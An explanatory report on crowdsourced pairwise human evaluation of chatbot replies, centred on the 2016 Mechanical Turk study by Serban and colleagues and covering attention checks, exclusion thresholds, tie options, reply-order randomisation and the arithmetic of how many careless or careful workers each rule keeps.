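# Crowdsourced pairwise evaluation of chatbot responses: attention checks, exclusion rules and the indeterminate option

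## How paid online workers compare two chatbot replies

Crowdsourced pairwise evaluation is a way to find out which of two chatbots people prefer. A researcher shows a paid online worker a conversation that stops partway, along with a possible next reply from each chatbot, and asks which reply is better. The worker picks one or, in many designs, declines to pick. After collecting hundreds or thousands of these judgements, the researcher calculates the percentage that each chatbot won and uses the results as evidence that one beats the other.

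The comparisons workers are given can look odd. *A Hierarchical Latent Variable Encoder-Decoder Model for Generating Dialogues* (Serban, Sordoni and colleagues, 2016) includes a screenshot of one from a study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, then a large marketplace for small online jobs. The screenshot, headed "Task 2 / 76", shows a conversation in which one person complains that it is still raining and suggests tomorrow instead. The other can't do tomorrow, proposes next week, and will probably go for a wander anyway. Reply A begins "sounds like a good day to me" and looks forward to a meeting. Reply B repeats the sentence "i'm sure you'll be fine" three times. A is probably better, though not good. The worker types A or B to choose the more appropriate reply, or C if neither is more appropriate.

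Serban and colleagues reported the parts of the procedure that determine the result: how they checked for careless workers, when they excluded a worker's answers, what workers could do when neither reply seemed better, and how often workers did so. This makes their study useful to examine in detail, even though its chatbots are now obsolete.

### Why researchers ask people

Collecting judgments from paid workers is slow, and most researchers would rather compute a score. Dialogue researchers adopted BLEU, a machine translation metric that measures how many short word sequences a system's output shares with a reference text written by a human. They used the reply a person had actually given in the conversation as the reference.

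A message can have many good replies. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a friend who proposes seeing a movie. The reference reply declines and suggests something active instead. A chatbot that answered "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" would get a BLEU score of 0 because its answer shares no words with the reference.

Liu and colleagues compared automatic scores for chatbot replies with ratings from 25 volunteers in their computer science department. The volunteers rated replies from 1 to 5, with five replies for each of 20 Twitter conversations and another 20 conversations from a technical support channel for the Ubuntu operating system. The researchers dropped two volunteers whose ratings agreed too little with everyone else's. They then measured correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement in ranking and 0 means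 no relation. The ratings from two random halves of the volunteers correlated at about 0.95. On Twitter, the best word-overlap score, a version of BLEU based on single words and pairs of words, had a correlation of 0.36 with the human ratings, which fell to 0.20 once the researchers removed punctuation and very common words. On the Ubuntu conversations, no automatic score had a correlation distinguishable from zero.

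These coefficients are rough because they come from only a hundred replies per corpus. *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (2017) supports the overall finding, though, reporting even lower correlations for word-overlap scores. Four of the six people behind the 2016 critique also worked on the Mechanical Turk study, where they cited the critique as their reason for paying for human judgements.

*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) reviews the reasons for asking raters to compare two replies rather than mark each out of five, as Liu and colleagues did. People are less reliable at scoring things on an absolute scale than at telling two things apart. Raters use the scale differently from one another, and the pool of raters changes over time, so a 3.8 from last year may not mean the same as a 3.8 from this year. Comparison avoids some of these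 problems because the same person sees both replies at the same time. It requires more work when there are many systems, because k systems make k(k − 1)/2 pairs and each new system needs fresh comparisons with the old ones.

Smith and colleagues tried five evaluation methods, including pairwise comparison, on the same models, and none was best in every case. Rating one model at a time worked well when similar models differed slightly in quality, for example because one had more parameters. Choosing between two replies at each turn worked well when the models clearly differed in how well their replies fitted the preceding lines. The systems in the 2016 study were built in quite different ways and the question was about fit, so pairwise comparison looks like a sound choice there.

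### What the marketplace did

On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a requester posts tasks and workers do them, according to the AWS documentation page *Amazon Mechanical Turk core concepts*. Each unit of work is called a Human Intelligence Task, or HIT. The requester decides how many different workers may do the same HIT, and each time a worker accepts one, the system creates an assignment that belongs to that worker alone.

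Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk browsed a list of tasks, called HITs, each with a description, a reward and a time limit. According to AWS's *The Amazon Mechanical Turk marketplace*, they skipped tasks that seemed to pay too little for the effort. After a worker submitted an assignment, the requester either approved it and released the payment or rejected it and withheld the payment. If the requester did neither within 30 days, the system approved the work automatically. Amazon did not take part in the decision. Workers who thought a rejection was unfair could write to the requester, but Amazon warned in its *FAQs* that some requesters did not check their messages every day.

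Rejecting work means refusing to pay for it, while excluding a worker means leaving that person's judgements out of the analysis. A researcher can pay for a session in full and still discard the data. Serban and colleagues mention only discarding responses.

Amazon designed the platform for very small jobs. In the documentation's example, a project to categorise 10,000 images becomes 10,000 separate tasks. Serban and colleagues instead packed 70 to 90 comparisons into each HIT. This makes the job tedious, but researchers can include several test questions in a run of 76 screens and use them to judge the worker, which is almost impossible with a single answer.

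### The 2016 study, step by step

Serban and colleagues had built a dialogue system called VHRED and wanted to know whether its replies were better than those of three others.

- The LSTM baseline is a neural network that reads the conversation as one string of words and writes its reply a word at a time.
- HRED first condenses each message and then condenses the sequence of messages, so that the latest message does not drown out the earlier ones.
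- VHRED is HRED with a random draw before each reply. The idea is that the draw settles something like the topic or sentiment of the reply before the network starts choosing words.
- The TF-IDF baseline writes nothing. It looks up an existing reply in a collection by matching words, with rare words counting for more.

The researchers compared VHRED with each of the other models on Twitter conversations. They left the Ubuntu conversations out of the human study because judging a technical answer usually takes technical knowledge, which they did not expect most workers to have.

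Each pair of systems was compared in two experiments. Conversations had at least 80 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks) in the long-context experiment and at least 20 in the short-context one. These are only minimums, so the short-context experiment, as described, could also include long conversations, such as one of 90 tokens. Any difference between the two sets of results therefore probably understates the effect of context length.

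The researchers drew the examples at random from a test set of 10,000 dialogues. A program removed conversations with profanity or with characters outside the basic English set. The character filter catches Russian but misses most Dutch, and the corpus had a fair amount of Dutch, so they also skimmed the conversations by hand and removed about one in 80. They required at least three turns of context so that workers would judge a reply to a conversation, not an isolated sentence. They also dropped any example in which either reply had fewer than five tokens.

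Because of the five-token filter, workers compared the systems only where both had produced replies of modest length. Serban and colleagues say that the LSTM baseline relies on safe, generic replies, and give an example in which it answered "lol" while VHRED said something about the gym and getting its hair done. They suspect that people might prefer the "lol", but no worker in the study could have seen that example, because "lol" is only one token.

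A session began with brief instructions and a simple example. The researchers did not tell workers that a computer had written any of the replies. Workers then went through the examples one by one and chose the reply most appropriate to the conversation. They could choose neither if they had no preference or could not follow the conversation, since the tweets were full of slang and unfamiliar topics. The researchers called these judgements "indeterminable" and reported them as ties in their results table.

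The researchers scattered four attention checks through the session. They thought these items were trivial and that anybody who understood the task should get them right. If a worker failed more than one, the researchers discarded all of that worker's responses.

Taken literally, the numbers published by Serban and colleagues are inconsistent. They report running 3 to 5 HITs for each pair of models, with 3 or 4 workers per HIT, and collecting 5,363 preferences in 69 HITs. But 69 HITs with at least 70 examples and at least 3 workers each would have produced at least 14,490 preferences. Dividing 5,363 by 69 gives about 78 preferences per HIT, which is the length of one worker's session. The 69 "HITs" are therefore probably 69 sessions, which Amazon calls assignments.

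The other figures are consistent with this reading. Three pairs of systems at two context lengths make six experiments. At 3 to 5 HITs per experiment, that makes 18 to 30 HITs, and at 3 or 4 workers per HIT, 54 to 120 sessions. If this reading is right, at most 69 people supplied the judgements, and fewer if anyone did more than one HIT.

### Why the replies change places

Serban and colleagues randomized the order of the examples and of the two replies within each example, so VHRED's reply was sometimes A and sometimes B. This is easy to do and removes a source of error.

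Suppose that two systems are equally good, but that in 5% of judgements the worker picks the second reply regardless of content. If one system always comes second, it wins 52.5% to 47.5%, and a researcher might well publish the five-point gap. With random order, each system gets half of those thoughtless votes and the score is 50–50. The thoughtless votes stay in the data and pull every result slightly towards a draw, but this is a much smaller problem than favouring one system. Similarly, a worker who always presses A votes for each system about half the time under random order.

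*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) uses judgements on pairs of replies bought from the data vendor Scale AI, with three to five annotators per pair. Annotators preferred the second reply in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, a gap of about five percentage points. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have supplied the second reply more often, or that annotators may have favoured the reply they read last, but they could not tell which. Randomising the order of the replies would have put strong models in each position about equally often, so a gap of that size would have pointed to annotators favouring the last reply.

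The position of a reply seems to affect people's judgements only mildly. *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment in which people ranked four replies shown side by side, found a slight preference for replies further to the right. Language models used in place of the human raters had a far stronger preference for replies further to the left. In one condition, they ranked the reply in the first position best in 44.9% of trials and the one in the last position best in 7.2%, where chance would give 25% each. Studies now routinely randomise the order. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), for instance, describes an experiment that randomised the positions anew on every trial.

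### What the workers preferred

The results below are percentages of judgements, from VHRED's side, with 90% confidence intervals. A win means that the worker preferred VHRED's reply.

| VHRED against | Short: wins | Short: losses | Short: ties | Long: wins | Long: losses | Long: ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 32.3 ± 2.4 | 42.5 ± 2.6 | 25.2 ± 2.3 | 41.9 ± 2.2 | 36.8 ± 2.2 | 21.3 ± 1.9 |
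| HRED | 42.0 ± 2.8 | 31.9 ± 2.6 | 26.2 ± 2.5 | 41.5 ± 2.8 | 29.4 ± 2.6 | 29.1 ± 2.6 |
| TF-IDF | 51.6 ± 3.3 | 17.9 ± 2.5 | 30.4 ± 3.0 | 47.9 ± 3.4 | 11.7 ± 2.2 | 40.3 ± 3.4 |

VHRED won five of the six comparisons and lost to the LSTM baseline on short contexts by about ten points. Ties made up between a fifth and two fifths of all judgements, so VHRED won a majority only once.

The table doesn't give the number of judgements for each comparison, but we can estimate it from the intervals. For a share p of n independent judgements, the 90% interval is p plus or minus 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For TF-IDF on long contexts, a share of 47.9% and a margin of 3.4 points give an n of a little under 600. The same calculation gives about 630 for TF-IDF on short contexts, 850 and 830 for HRED, and 1,000 and 1,300 for the LSTM. The total is roughly 5,200, close enough to 5,363 to suggest that Serban and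 colleagues used this formula or a very similar one.

The judgements were not independent, because three or four workers judged the same example and each worker judged dozens of examples. At 78 judgements a session, the long-context comparison with TF-IDF rests on seven or eight sessions. If one of those workers had unusual taste or was not reading, that person alone could have shifted the result by several points, and the printed interval does not account for this. The true intervals are almost certainly wider.

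Uncertainty in the percentages hardly matters for most rows, where the gaps are large, such as 47.9% against 11.7%. It matters more for VHRED's long-context win over the LSTM baseline, where the margin is only 5.1 points. Because a vote for one system is a vote the other does not get, the margin is less certain than either percentage alone. Its uncertainty would be about plus or minus 4.0 points at the 90% level even if every judgement were independent. Workers and examples were repeated, so the true uncertainty is probably larger and the win could easily be noise. The claim that VHRED does better than the LSTM on long conversations therefore has weaker support than the table suggests.

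Serban and colleagues attributed the short-context loss to the LSTM baseline's tendency to produce bland replies that suit almost any conversation. A worker who has to pick the most *appropriate* reply will often pick the bland one, since longer and more specific replies are more likely to contain a small mistake. They also argued that blandness makes for dull conversations and that a system that produces only bland replies is undesirable whatever the workers preferred. This may well be true, but the human study can't support it, because nobody asked the workers which reply was more interesting. Smith and colleagues later asked workers about preference, humanness and interestingness in separate questions. However the question is worded, a worker who sees one reply to a fixed conversation can't notice that the chatbot gives the same reply every time.

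### Crowdworkers or laboratory judges

Serban and colleagues recruited judges on Mechanical Turk rather than in a laboratory, though they conceded that laboratory judges usually produce less noise and agree with each other more. Mechanical Turk offered a larger and more varied pool of workers, which they expected to reduce cultural and geographic bias. It also let other groups repeat the experiment easily, which they thought important for comparing future systems.

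The trade-off they describe is real. Several of them had just used 25 volunteers from one computer science department for the study of automatic metrics, a very narrow sample of Twitter users. Smith and colleagues report the same trade-off with expert raters, who agree more and detect differences better but are harder to recruit, which makes the work harder to reproduce. Still, the crowdsourced study had at most 69 sessions spread over six experiments, so its raters were probably less varied than the size of the marketplace would suggest.

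The argument from replication has weakened more, because Amazon has closed Mechanical Turk. The service stopped taking new customers on July 30, 2026, and Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026) gives September 30 as the date of permanent closure. Requesters had until October 30 to approve or reject the last submissions. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) noted that Amazon gave no specific reason and named no official replacement. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) lists Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific among the companies that now recruit people for this kind of work. Scale AI and Mercor supply labour for training and testing AI systems, while Prolific and CloudResearch, through its Connect panel, recruit research participants.

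A group that repeated the 2016 experiment with identical screens would still be asking a different population, with different pay and screening. The protocol has changed little. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people through Prolific at £9 an hour to compare 28 current models two at a time, with a tie option. Their participants talked to both models at once for at least three turns about a topic they chose, whereas Serban's workers read other people's tweets.

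*LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of how chatbots place advertisements in their replies, follows the original procedure more closely. It uses a conversation, two replies, a choice of A, B or tie, random order, and two attention checks. However, its judges were 12 students and researchers rather than crowd workers.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), by contrast, used 300 Prolific participants at a time and put a single pair of replies in each assignment. Each assignment paid $1.00, or about four minutes' work at the study's stated rate of $15 an hour, which is too short for four checks and a pass mark. The researchers relied instead on screening people beforehand, accepting only those with an approval rate of at least 99% who had also passed Prolific's assessment for AI tasks, and asked every participant to justify the choice in a sentence or so.

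## What attention checks look like and what they detect

The simplest attention check in a pairwise comparison makes one of the two replies obviously bad. Suppose someone writes that the airline has cancelled their flight and they will miss their sister's wedding. Reply A asks whether there is a later flight. Reply B is "The potatoes became a lawyer on Tuesday." Anyone who chooses B either wasn't reading or thought the job was to pick the worse reply.

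An attention check with one absurd reply has the same format as the rest of the task. In 2016 it would have blended in especially well, because genuine chatbot replies could be nearly as bad. Chatbots now seldom write anything that bad, so an absurd reply stands out and an experienced worker may guess that it is a test. Workers can also pass without reading the conversation, because they can see that one reply is gibberish. It would be better to replace the gibberish with a sensible answer to some other conversation, such as a tip about cooking rice, because workers would then have to read the conversation to see that the reply doesn't fit.

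### Other kinds of check

An instructed-response check tells the worker which button to press. For example, halfway through the session, the researcher might replace the usual question with "To show that you are reading, choose B here." This catches people who press buttons without looking at the screen, but not people who have misunderstood the task, because a worker who has picked the worse reply in every comparison can still follow the instruction. If the researcher puts the instruction inside one of the replies, a careful worker may think a chatbot wrote it and judge that reply to be worse.

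In a longer version, called an instructional manipulation check, the researcher hides the instruction in a paragraph above an ordinary-looking question. *Attention checks and how to use them* (2023), a literature review, advises against long checks and recommends ones that participants can't easily spot, though experienced workers learn to spot them. Prolific's *Failed attention checks* suggests that people on Mechanical Turk may know how to pass without reading everything, but Prolific was a competitor and had a reason to think so.

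An impossible-experience question asks about something nobody has done, such as "Have you used a chatbot while standing on the Moon?" A worker who answers yes may be clicking without reading, or may be claiming every experience they are asked about in the hope of qualifying for more work. The question can therefore detect dishonesty, which an absurd pair can't. It misses anyone who answers no to everything, and it sometimes flags honest people. Curran and Hauser (2019) had people think aloud as they answered items of this kind (a standard example is "I am paid biweekly by leprechauns"). Some gave valid reasons for the supposedly impossible answer. This happened much more with some items than with others, and items researchers had developed for the purpose tended to work better than improvised ones.

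A comprehension question tests whether the worker has understood the instructions: "Should you choose the reply that fits the conversation, the reply you agree with, or the longer reply?" It catches honest workers who misunderstand the task. Because it comes at the start, it can't show whether a worker is still reading at comparison 60. Prolific's *Why do you need checks in your study?* requires researchers to give people at least two chances and never to reject anyone's work for failing. That seems fair, since unclear instructions can cause a wrong answer. But if the question has only two possible answers, a worker who fails the first time can pass by choosing the other one.

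To use a repeated item, the researcher shows an earlier comparison again with the replies swapped, for example comparison 12 again as comparison 60. A worker who always presses A will contradict the earlier choice every time, and a random clicker who has to pick one reply will do so about half the time. The researcher doesn't need to decide which reply is right. However, a worker can be consistent for a bad reason, such as always choosing the longer reply, and a careful worker may change their mind about a close pair. Morning Consult's *Using effective attention checks in surveys* found that respondents rarely failed checks based on consistency.

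Contradictory answers can still reveal a great deal when there are many of them. Kay (2025) gave people 27 pairs of opposite statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". On Prolific and CloudResearch's Connect panel, people who agreed with one statement mostly tended to disagree with its opposite. On Mechanical Turk, over 96% of the pairs were positively correlated, meaning that people who agreed with one statement also tended to agree with its opposite. Screening the data with common attention checks did not solve the problem, apparently because many workers passed the checks and still gave contradictory answers.

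A required written reason is harder to fake. A worker who chooses A has to add something like "A asks about another flight, B ignores the problem." A researcher can tell from this whether the worker read the conversation, understood the question and had a sensible basis for the choice. However, someone has to read all the reasons, and the method misses workers who write "A is more relevant" every time and, now, those who ask an AI for the sentence.

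Setting a minimum length for workers' written reasons would save labour, but it would probably remove more votes for the terser chatbot than for the other. Smith and colleagues asked for a reason after every choice. When they compared two versions of a chatbot that differed only in reply length, workers who chose the longer reply wrote 8.85 words on average to explain their choice, and workers who chose the shorter one wrote 7.70.

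The last kind is a qualifying test, which workers take before the real task. They might judge ten pairs for which experts have already agreed on the better reply, and continue only if they get at least nine right. This is the best of these methods for detecting a lack of skill, because the researcher can make the test pairs as hard as the real ones. It can't detect workers who try hard on the test and then stop trying.

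### How dialogue researchers have screened workers

Smith and colleagues gave each new worker a qualifying test with one conversation and four pairs of replies. One reply in each pair was clearly better, and workers had two tries to get all four right. If a try means answering all four again, someone clicking at random has a 1 in 16 chance of passing each time, or about 12% over both tries. The test is a decent filter against people who don't read, but the pairs were easy enough that it can't have filtered out many people with poor judgement.

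The attention-check pairs may also have taught workers to prefer longer replies. In the published example, one pair sets "Ok. Cool" against a couple of encouraging sentences, and another sets "Hi." against a longer greeting with some news about the speaker's day. The longer reply is presumably the right answer in both. The workers' later comparisons included two chatbots that differed only in reply length, and they preferred the one with longer replies. They may well have preferred it without the checks, but a study of whether people like long replies should not begin with checks that mark workers wrong for choosing short ones.

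Smith and colleagues then examined the messages their workers had sent while chatting with the bots. They removed all of a worker's ratings if that person's messages averaged fewer than three words, if several were in capital letters, if later messages repeated the first, or if any were offensive. They did the same if the worker opened with a greeting, because the software had already said "Hi!" on the worker's behalf. Most of these rules identify people who were making no effort, but the greeting rule seems harsh, since plenty of attentive people would say hello. None of these rules can be used in a design like the 2016 study's, where workers only pressed a letter.

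In *Leveraging Explicit Reasoning for Inference Integration in Commonsense-Augmented Dialogue Models*, Finch and Choi (2024) asked three Mechanical Turk workers to choose the better of two replies to the same conversation on each of four qualities and to explain their reasoning. In pilot studies, they admitted only workers in the United States or Canada with at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 98%, but these workers often wrote explanations that were invalid or made no sense.

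Approval records were always a weak sign of worker quality on Mechanical Turk because work could be approved automatically. Kay found that recruiting only workers with high productivity and reputation did not eliminate contradictory answers. Finch and Choi addressed this by screening workers with a task identical to the real one and judging their written explanations. This left just over thirty workers. These workers' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), ranged from 0.44 for naturalness to 0.60 for specificity, which is respectable for questions of taste.

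In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) hid a broken chatbot among genuine ones. It picked its replies at random from old dialogues and replaced some of their words with words from a different dialogue. Each worker held six conversations of at least ten messages, five with genuine chatbots and one with the broken one, in shuffled order. After each conversation, the worker rated their agreement with seven statements from 0 to 100, for example that the chatbot was fun or that it stayed on topic. Ji and colleagues discarded a worker's data if their scores for the broken chatbot were not significantly lower than for the genuine ones, at the 5% level.

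They preferred this to planting known good conversations because a worker can pass that kind of check by giving everything a high score, and in their experience many workers try to. Workers can't do that in a pairwise comparison, where a vote for one reply is a vote against the other. A broken chatbot would still be useful as an extra opponent, since it could supply as many absurd replies as the researcher wanted without anyone having to write them.

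About two thirds of the workers passed: 69.5% of 249 in the first run, 56.0% of 248 in a second run with identical settings, and 69.0% of 248 in a run where the researchers chose the topic. The drop between the first two runs is too large to be due to chance, so the quality of the workers available on Mechanical Turk seems to have varied quite a lot. In all three runs, workers who failed spent slightly longer on each conversation than workers who passed, so excluding fast workers would not have removed them.

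Ji and colleagues also measured how well pairs of workers agreed. Among workers who passed, correlations were most often between 0.6 and 0.7. Among those who failed, they were spread almost evenly from strong disagreement to strong agreement, as they would be for random answers. Part of the difference may come from the check itself, because two workers who both mark down the broken chatbot will correlate for that reason alone if its scores are included. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Some of the workers they removed were probably attentive, because with one conversation per worker the test had only seven scores for the broken chatbot and could easily miss a real difference.

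### Attention and competence

A worker needs little more than attention to tell a real chatbot from a broken one, but may need knowledge or skill to choose between two good replies. For example, a user might ask whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood pressure tablets and get two fluent, friendly answers, one of which is dangerous. A worker who passed every attention check might still have no idea which answer to choose.

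Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, measured both things in the same people. They recruited 200 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, each with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. After some training, each worker read three documents and said whether a summary of each met six criteria, such as being grammatical and faithful to the document. The last document also had a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers.

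The attention check passed 138 workers (69%), but only 26 (13%) also matched the researchers' own answers with at most one mistake. So about four in five of the workers who were paying attention fell short on skill. That probably overstates how many were incompetent, since some criteria are matters of opinion, such as whether a summary captures what is most important. Even so, the gap is large, and a study that used only the attention check would have kept all 138 workers.

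The qualifying test did not guarantee lasting attention either. The 26 workers could go on to a longer task of rating 40 summaries, and 12 finished it. One of them usually submitted answers before someone reading at 130 words a minute could have finished the article. That is a slow pace for silent reading, so speed alone would be weak evidence of inattention, but this worker also agreed unusually little with the others. Excluding this worker raised Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, from 0.40 to 0.45 among the finishers.

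Workers who agree on how to rate summaries may still rate them wrongly, although researchers often treat agreement as a sign of quality. In a later task, workers who had passed the selection reached an alpha of 0.53, compared with 0.08 for 276 workers who had met only the basic requirements. Zhang and colleagues then compared ratings on a sample of 50 questions with expert judgement. For the selected workers the correlation was 0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.61 to 0.65, which is compatible with anything from clear disagreement to fairly good agreement. GPT-4 reached 0.83 on the same sample, so the expert answers were not arbitrary.

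When a preference study asks workers which reply they would rather receive, there is no right answer, and the researcher needs little from them beyond attention. Judging which reply is more accurate, or which better suits a conversation full of unfamiliar slang, also takes knowledge that easy attention checks don't test.

### Whether failing means not paying attention

Two experiments in *Comparing Types of Attentiveness Measures* (Lundmark, Silber and colleagues, 2023) show that it is unsafe to assume, as this report has so far, that people who fail an attention check weren't paying attention. The researchers randomly assigned members of a German panel (2,900 people) and a Swedish one (3,800) to different checks. The table gives the percentage who passed.

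| Check | Germany | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to answer "Strongly disagree" to "I am an attentive person", whatever one's true opinion | 66.6 | 68.7 |
| The same instruction without the contradiction | not tested | 93.7 |
| Agreeing with "I am currently taking part in a survey" | 82.0 | 99.0 |
| Counting the zeros in a table | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Adding 2 and 3 | 97.8 | 100.0 |
| Instruction to tick two named news sites in addition to one's real answer | not tested | 48.8 |
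| The same instruction without the contradiction | not tested | 67.7 |
| Saying whether one has taken part seriously | not tested | 99.8 |

Almost everyone managed to count zeros, which takes more concentration than ticking "Strongly disagree". The worst checks combine a question with an instruction not to answer it truthfully. An attentive person may well hesitate to deny being attentive, and across both kinds of instruction, the contradiction lowered the pass rate by 22 percentage points.

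Lundmark and colleagues asked the German respondents afterwards whether they had seen an instruction. Of those who had failed the first check in the table, 31% said there was no instruction, 18% said they had deliberately disobeyed it, and 51% said they had followed it. Some of that 51% may have said so to cover up their failure. But it seems wrong to call the deliberate refusers inattentive, since they had to read the instruction to refuse it. Failing one check was also a poor predictor of failing another. In Sweden, 74% of those who failed the first check passed a second one, compared with 86% of those who had passed the first.

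A check's layout and position also affect how many people pass it. YouGov asked people to select both "very interested" and "not at all interested" in answer to a question about their interest in politics. Removing a line break between the instruction and the question raised the pass rate by about 7 percentage points. The effect was strongest on small screens, where the break probably pushed the instruction out of view. 61% of the respondents were using a mobile device. Moving the check from about 30 seconds into the survey to about five and a half minutes in also raised the pass rate by about 7 points, although YouGov had predicted that it would fall as people got tired.

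Gordon and Cozzolino (2024), in *Checking the Checkers*, compared attention checks with separate measures of attention and found a strong relationship for every type of check. They also found that the type researchers use most had "shockingly low discriminability" between people with high and low attention. That type is probably the instructed response, which other researchers describe as the most popular. Gordon works for Prolific, which has a commercial interest in good checks, but that interest doesn't obviously favour one type over another.

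The largest body of evidence comes from Lundmark, Krosnick and colleagues (2025), in *Do Attention Checks Work in Removing Thoughtless Responding?* They analysed 66 rounds of data collection for online psychology experiments, with 194,433 respondents and a check at the end of each round. About 40% of the respondents failed. The average effect of the experiments was 0.02 among those who failed and 0.06 among those who passed. In 22 of the 66 datasets, the people who failed showed a statistically significant effect in the expected direction when analysed separately. Random clicking should have produced no effect, so the people who failed were, as a group, paying some attention, though less than those who passed.

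The type of check made a large difference here. A question about what the person had just read, such as who had sent the invitations in a story, best separated attentive from inattentive people. A direct instruction to select a certain answer did about half as well, and an instruction buried in a paragraph did not separate them at all. For chatbot comparisons, this suggests occasionally asking about the conversation itself, for example "What has happened to this person's flight?" Such a question has a clear answer and requires only reading that the task already involves.

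Using more checks also helps, according to *Careless responding detection revisited*. The paper measures the chance that a randomly chosen careless respondent does worse on the checks than a careful one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. This figure ranged from 0.62 to 0.83 with three items that had obvious answers, and from 0.89 to 0.98 with eight items in a different study. By this standard, the four checks in the 2016 study seem slightly too few, although an absurd pair is a different kind of item and may work better or worse.

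### Whether checks change the answers

A check could also spoil the data by making attentive people behave differently. Hauser and Schwarz (2015), in *It's a Trap! Instructional Manipulation Checks Prompt Systematic Thinking on "Tricky" Tasks*, gave people a buried instruction either before or after a reasoning test. One test was the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of maths problems in which the answer that comes to mind first is wrong. The other tested reasoning about probabilities. People who saw the instruction first scored higher on both, apparently because finding one trick led them to look for others.

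Kung, Kwok and Brown (2018), in *Are Attention Check Questions a Threat to Scale Validity?*, found no similar effect on ordinary survey answers. They gave Mechanical Turk workers a questionnaire with 24 statements about behaviour at work. The first experiment had 451 participants, half of whom saw two instructed responses among the statements. The second had 365, half of whom were given a buried instruction beforehand. Average scores did not differ significantly in either experiment, and people seemed to understand the statements in the same way with or without the checks. A follow-up by Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues, *Prior Exposure to Instructional Manipulation Checks does not Attenuate Survey Context Effects*, also found a limit to the effect, as a trap question did not reduce the influence of survey context on people's answers.

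These findings are compatible, because thinking harder improves your score on a puzzle with a tempting wrong answer but will hardly change your answer about whether you take extra breaks at work. Kung and colleagues suggest that their statements may have been too simple and concrete to show an effect, and that complex or ambiguous questions might be more affected.

The effect of a trap question on comparisons of chatbot replies may depend on the replies. Choosing between two short, casual replies to a tweet is mostly a matter of impression, so a trap would probably change little. Comparing two long answers, one of which contains a plausible mistake, is much more like the puzzles, and a worker whom a trap has put on guard might find the mistake and vote differently. That would be welcome in a study of accuracy, but a study of what people prefer in everyday use would then overstate how carefully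 they read. Randomizing the order of the replies doesn't solve this, because the extra suspicion counts against whichever chatbot makes more mistakes, wherever its reply appears. Researchers can reduce the risk by using checks that don't feel like tricks, such as a plain question about the conversation or a pair in which one reply belongs to a different conversation.

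## How many failed checks should remove a worker

A single check is weak evidence about a worker, because people who click at random sometimes pass and careful people sometimes fail. The researcher therefore has to decide how many failures to allow. A higher limit excludes fewer careful workers but keeps more careless ones. Serban and colleagues used four checks and allowed one failure. They gave no reason for those numbers, but we can calculate how often their rule would keep a careless worker or exclude a careful one.

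### The arithmetic of four checks

Suppose a worker has the same probability p of passing every check, and the result of one check doesn't affect the next. The chance of passing all four is p⁴. The chance of failing exactly one is 4p³(1 − p), because the failure could come on any of the four. Under the 2016 rule, the worker stays in the study in both cases, so the chance of staying is p⁴ + 4p³(1 − p). If one failure were enough to remove a worker, the chance would be p⁴.

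| Worker | p | Survives if one failure is allowed | Survives if none is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random clicker using A and B | 1/2 | 31% (5/16) | 6% |
| Random clicker using A, B and C | 1/3 | 11% (1/9) | 1.2% |
| Reads half the items, guesses among three keys on the rest | 2/3 | 59% | 20% |
| Careful worker who slips on 5% of checks | 0.95 | 98.6% | 81.5% |

The 2016 rule discards only 1.4% of careful workers. Excluding workers after one failed check removes most of the random clickers who would otherwise get through, but it also discards 18.5% of careful workers.

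The figures for three keys depend on whether pressing C, the key for "neither", counts as failing a check. C is a wrong answer when one reply is obviously better, and Serban and colleagues probably scored it that way, though they don't say so. If they counted only votes for the bad reply as failures, a random clicker would pass each check two times in three and avoid removal 59% of the time. Researchers who offer a third option should therefore say whether choosing it fails a check.

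Some careless workers press the same key throughout. If the right answer to each of the four checks is randomly A or B, a worker who always presses A has a 31% chance of being kept, the same as one who chooses between A and B at random. If the researcher instead makes A right in two checks and B right in the other two, a worker who always presses A fails exactly two and is always removed. This requires no extra checks, and the order of the replies can still be random in the real comparisons.

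A worker who reads only half the items is much harder to catch than one who always clicks at random. They pass every check they read and a third of those they guess, which gives p = 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3. The 2016 rule keeps most such workers, although half their judgements are guesses. They may well be more common than workers who always click at random. In the psychology experiments that Lundmark, Krosnick and colleagues analysed, people who failed a check were still, as a group, paying some attention.

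The number of careless workers who remain also depends on how many started. Suppose 20 of 100 workers click at random and the other 80 are careful but fail 5% of checks. Under the 2016 rule, about 79 of the careful workers remain. If the random clickers use all three keys, about two of them also remain, making up 2.7% of the workers left. If they use only A and B, about six remain, or 7.3%.

If the researcher forgave no failures, only about 65 of the careful workers would remain. That would mean losing 14 more careful workers to remove two more random clickers, or five more if the clickers use two keys. This is usually not worthwhile unless careful workers are cheap and easy to replace.

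These pools contain no half-readers, meaning workers who guess half the time. In a pool of 60 careful workers, 20 half-readers and 20 random clickers who use three keys, the 2016 rule leaves about 59 careful workers, 12 half-readers and 2 random clickers. Almost all the random clickers are gone, but about one in six of the remaining workers is a half-reader.

### Why failures come in clusters

The formula assumes that a worker's failures on different checks are independent. Under that assumption, a careful worker who slips on 5% of checks would fail all four about once in 160,000 sessions. The actual rate must be far higher, because someone who thinks the job is to pick the worse reply will fail every absurd pair even when reading attentively.

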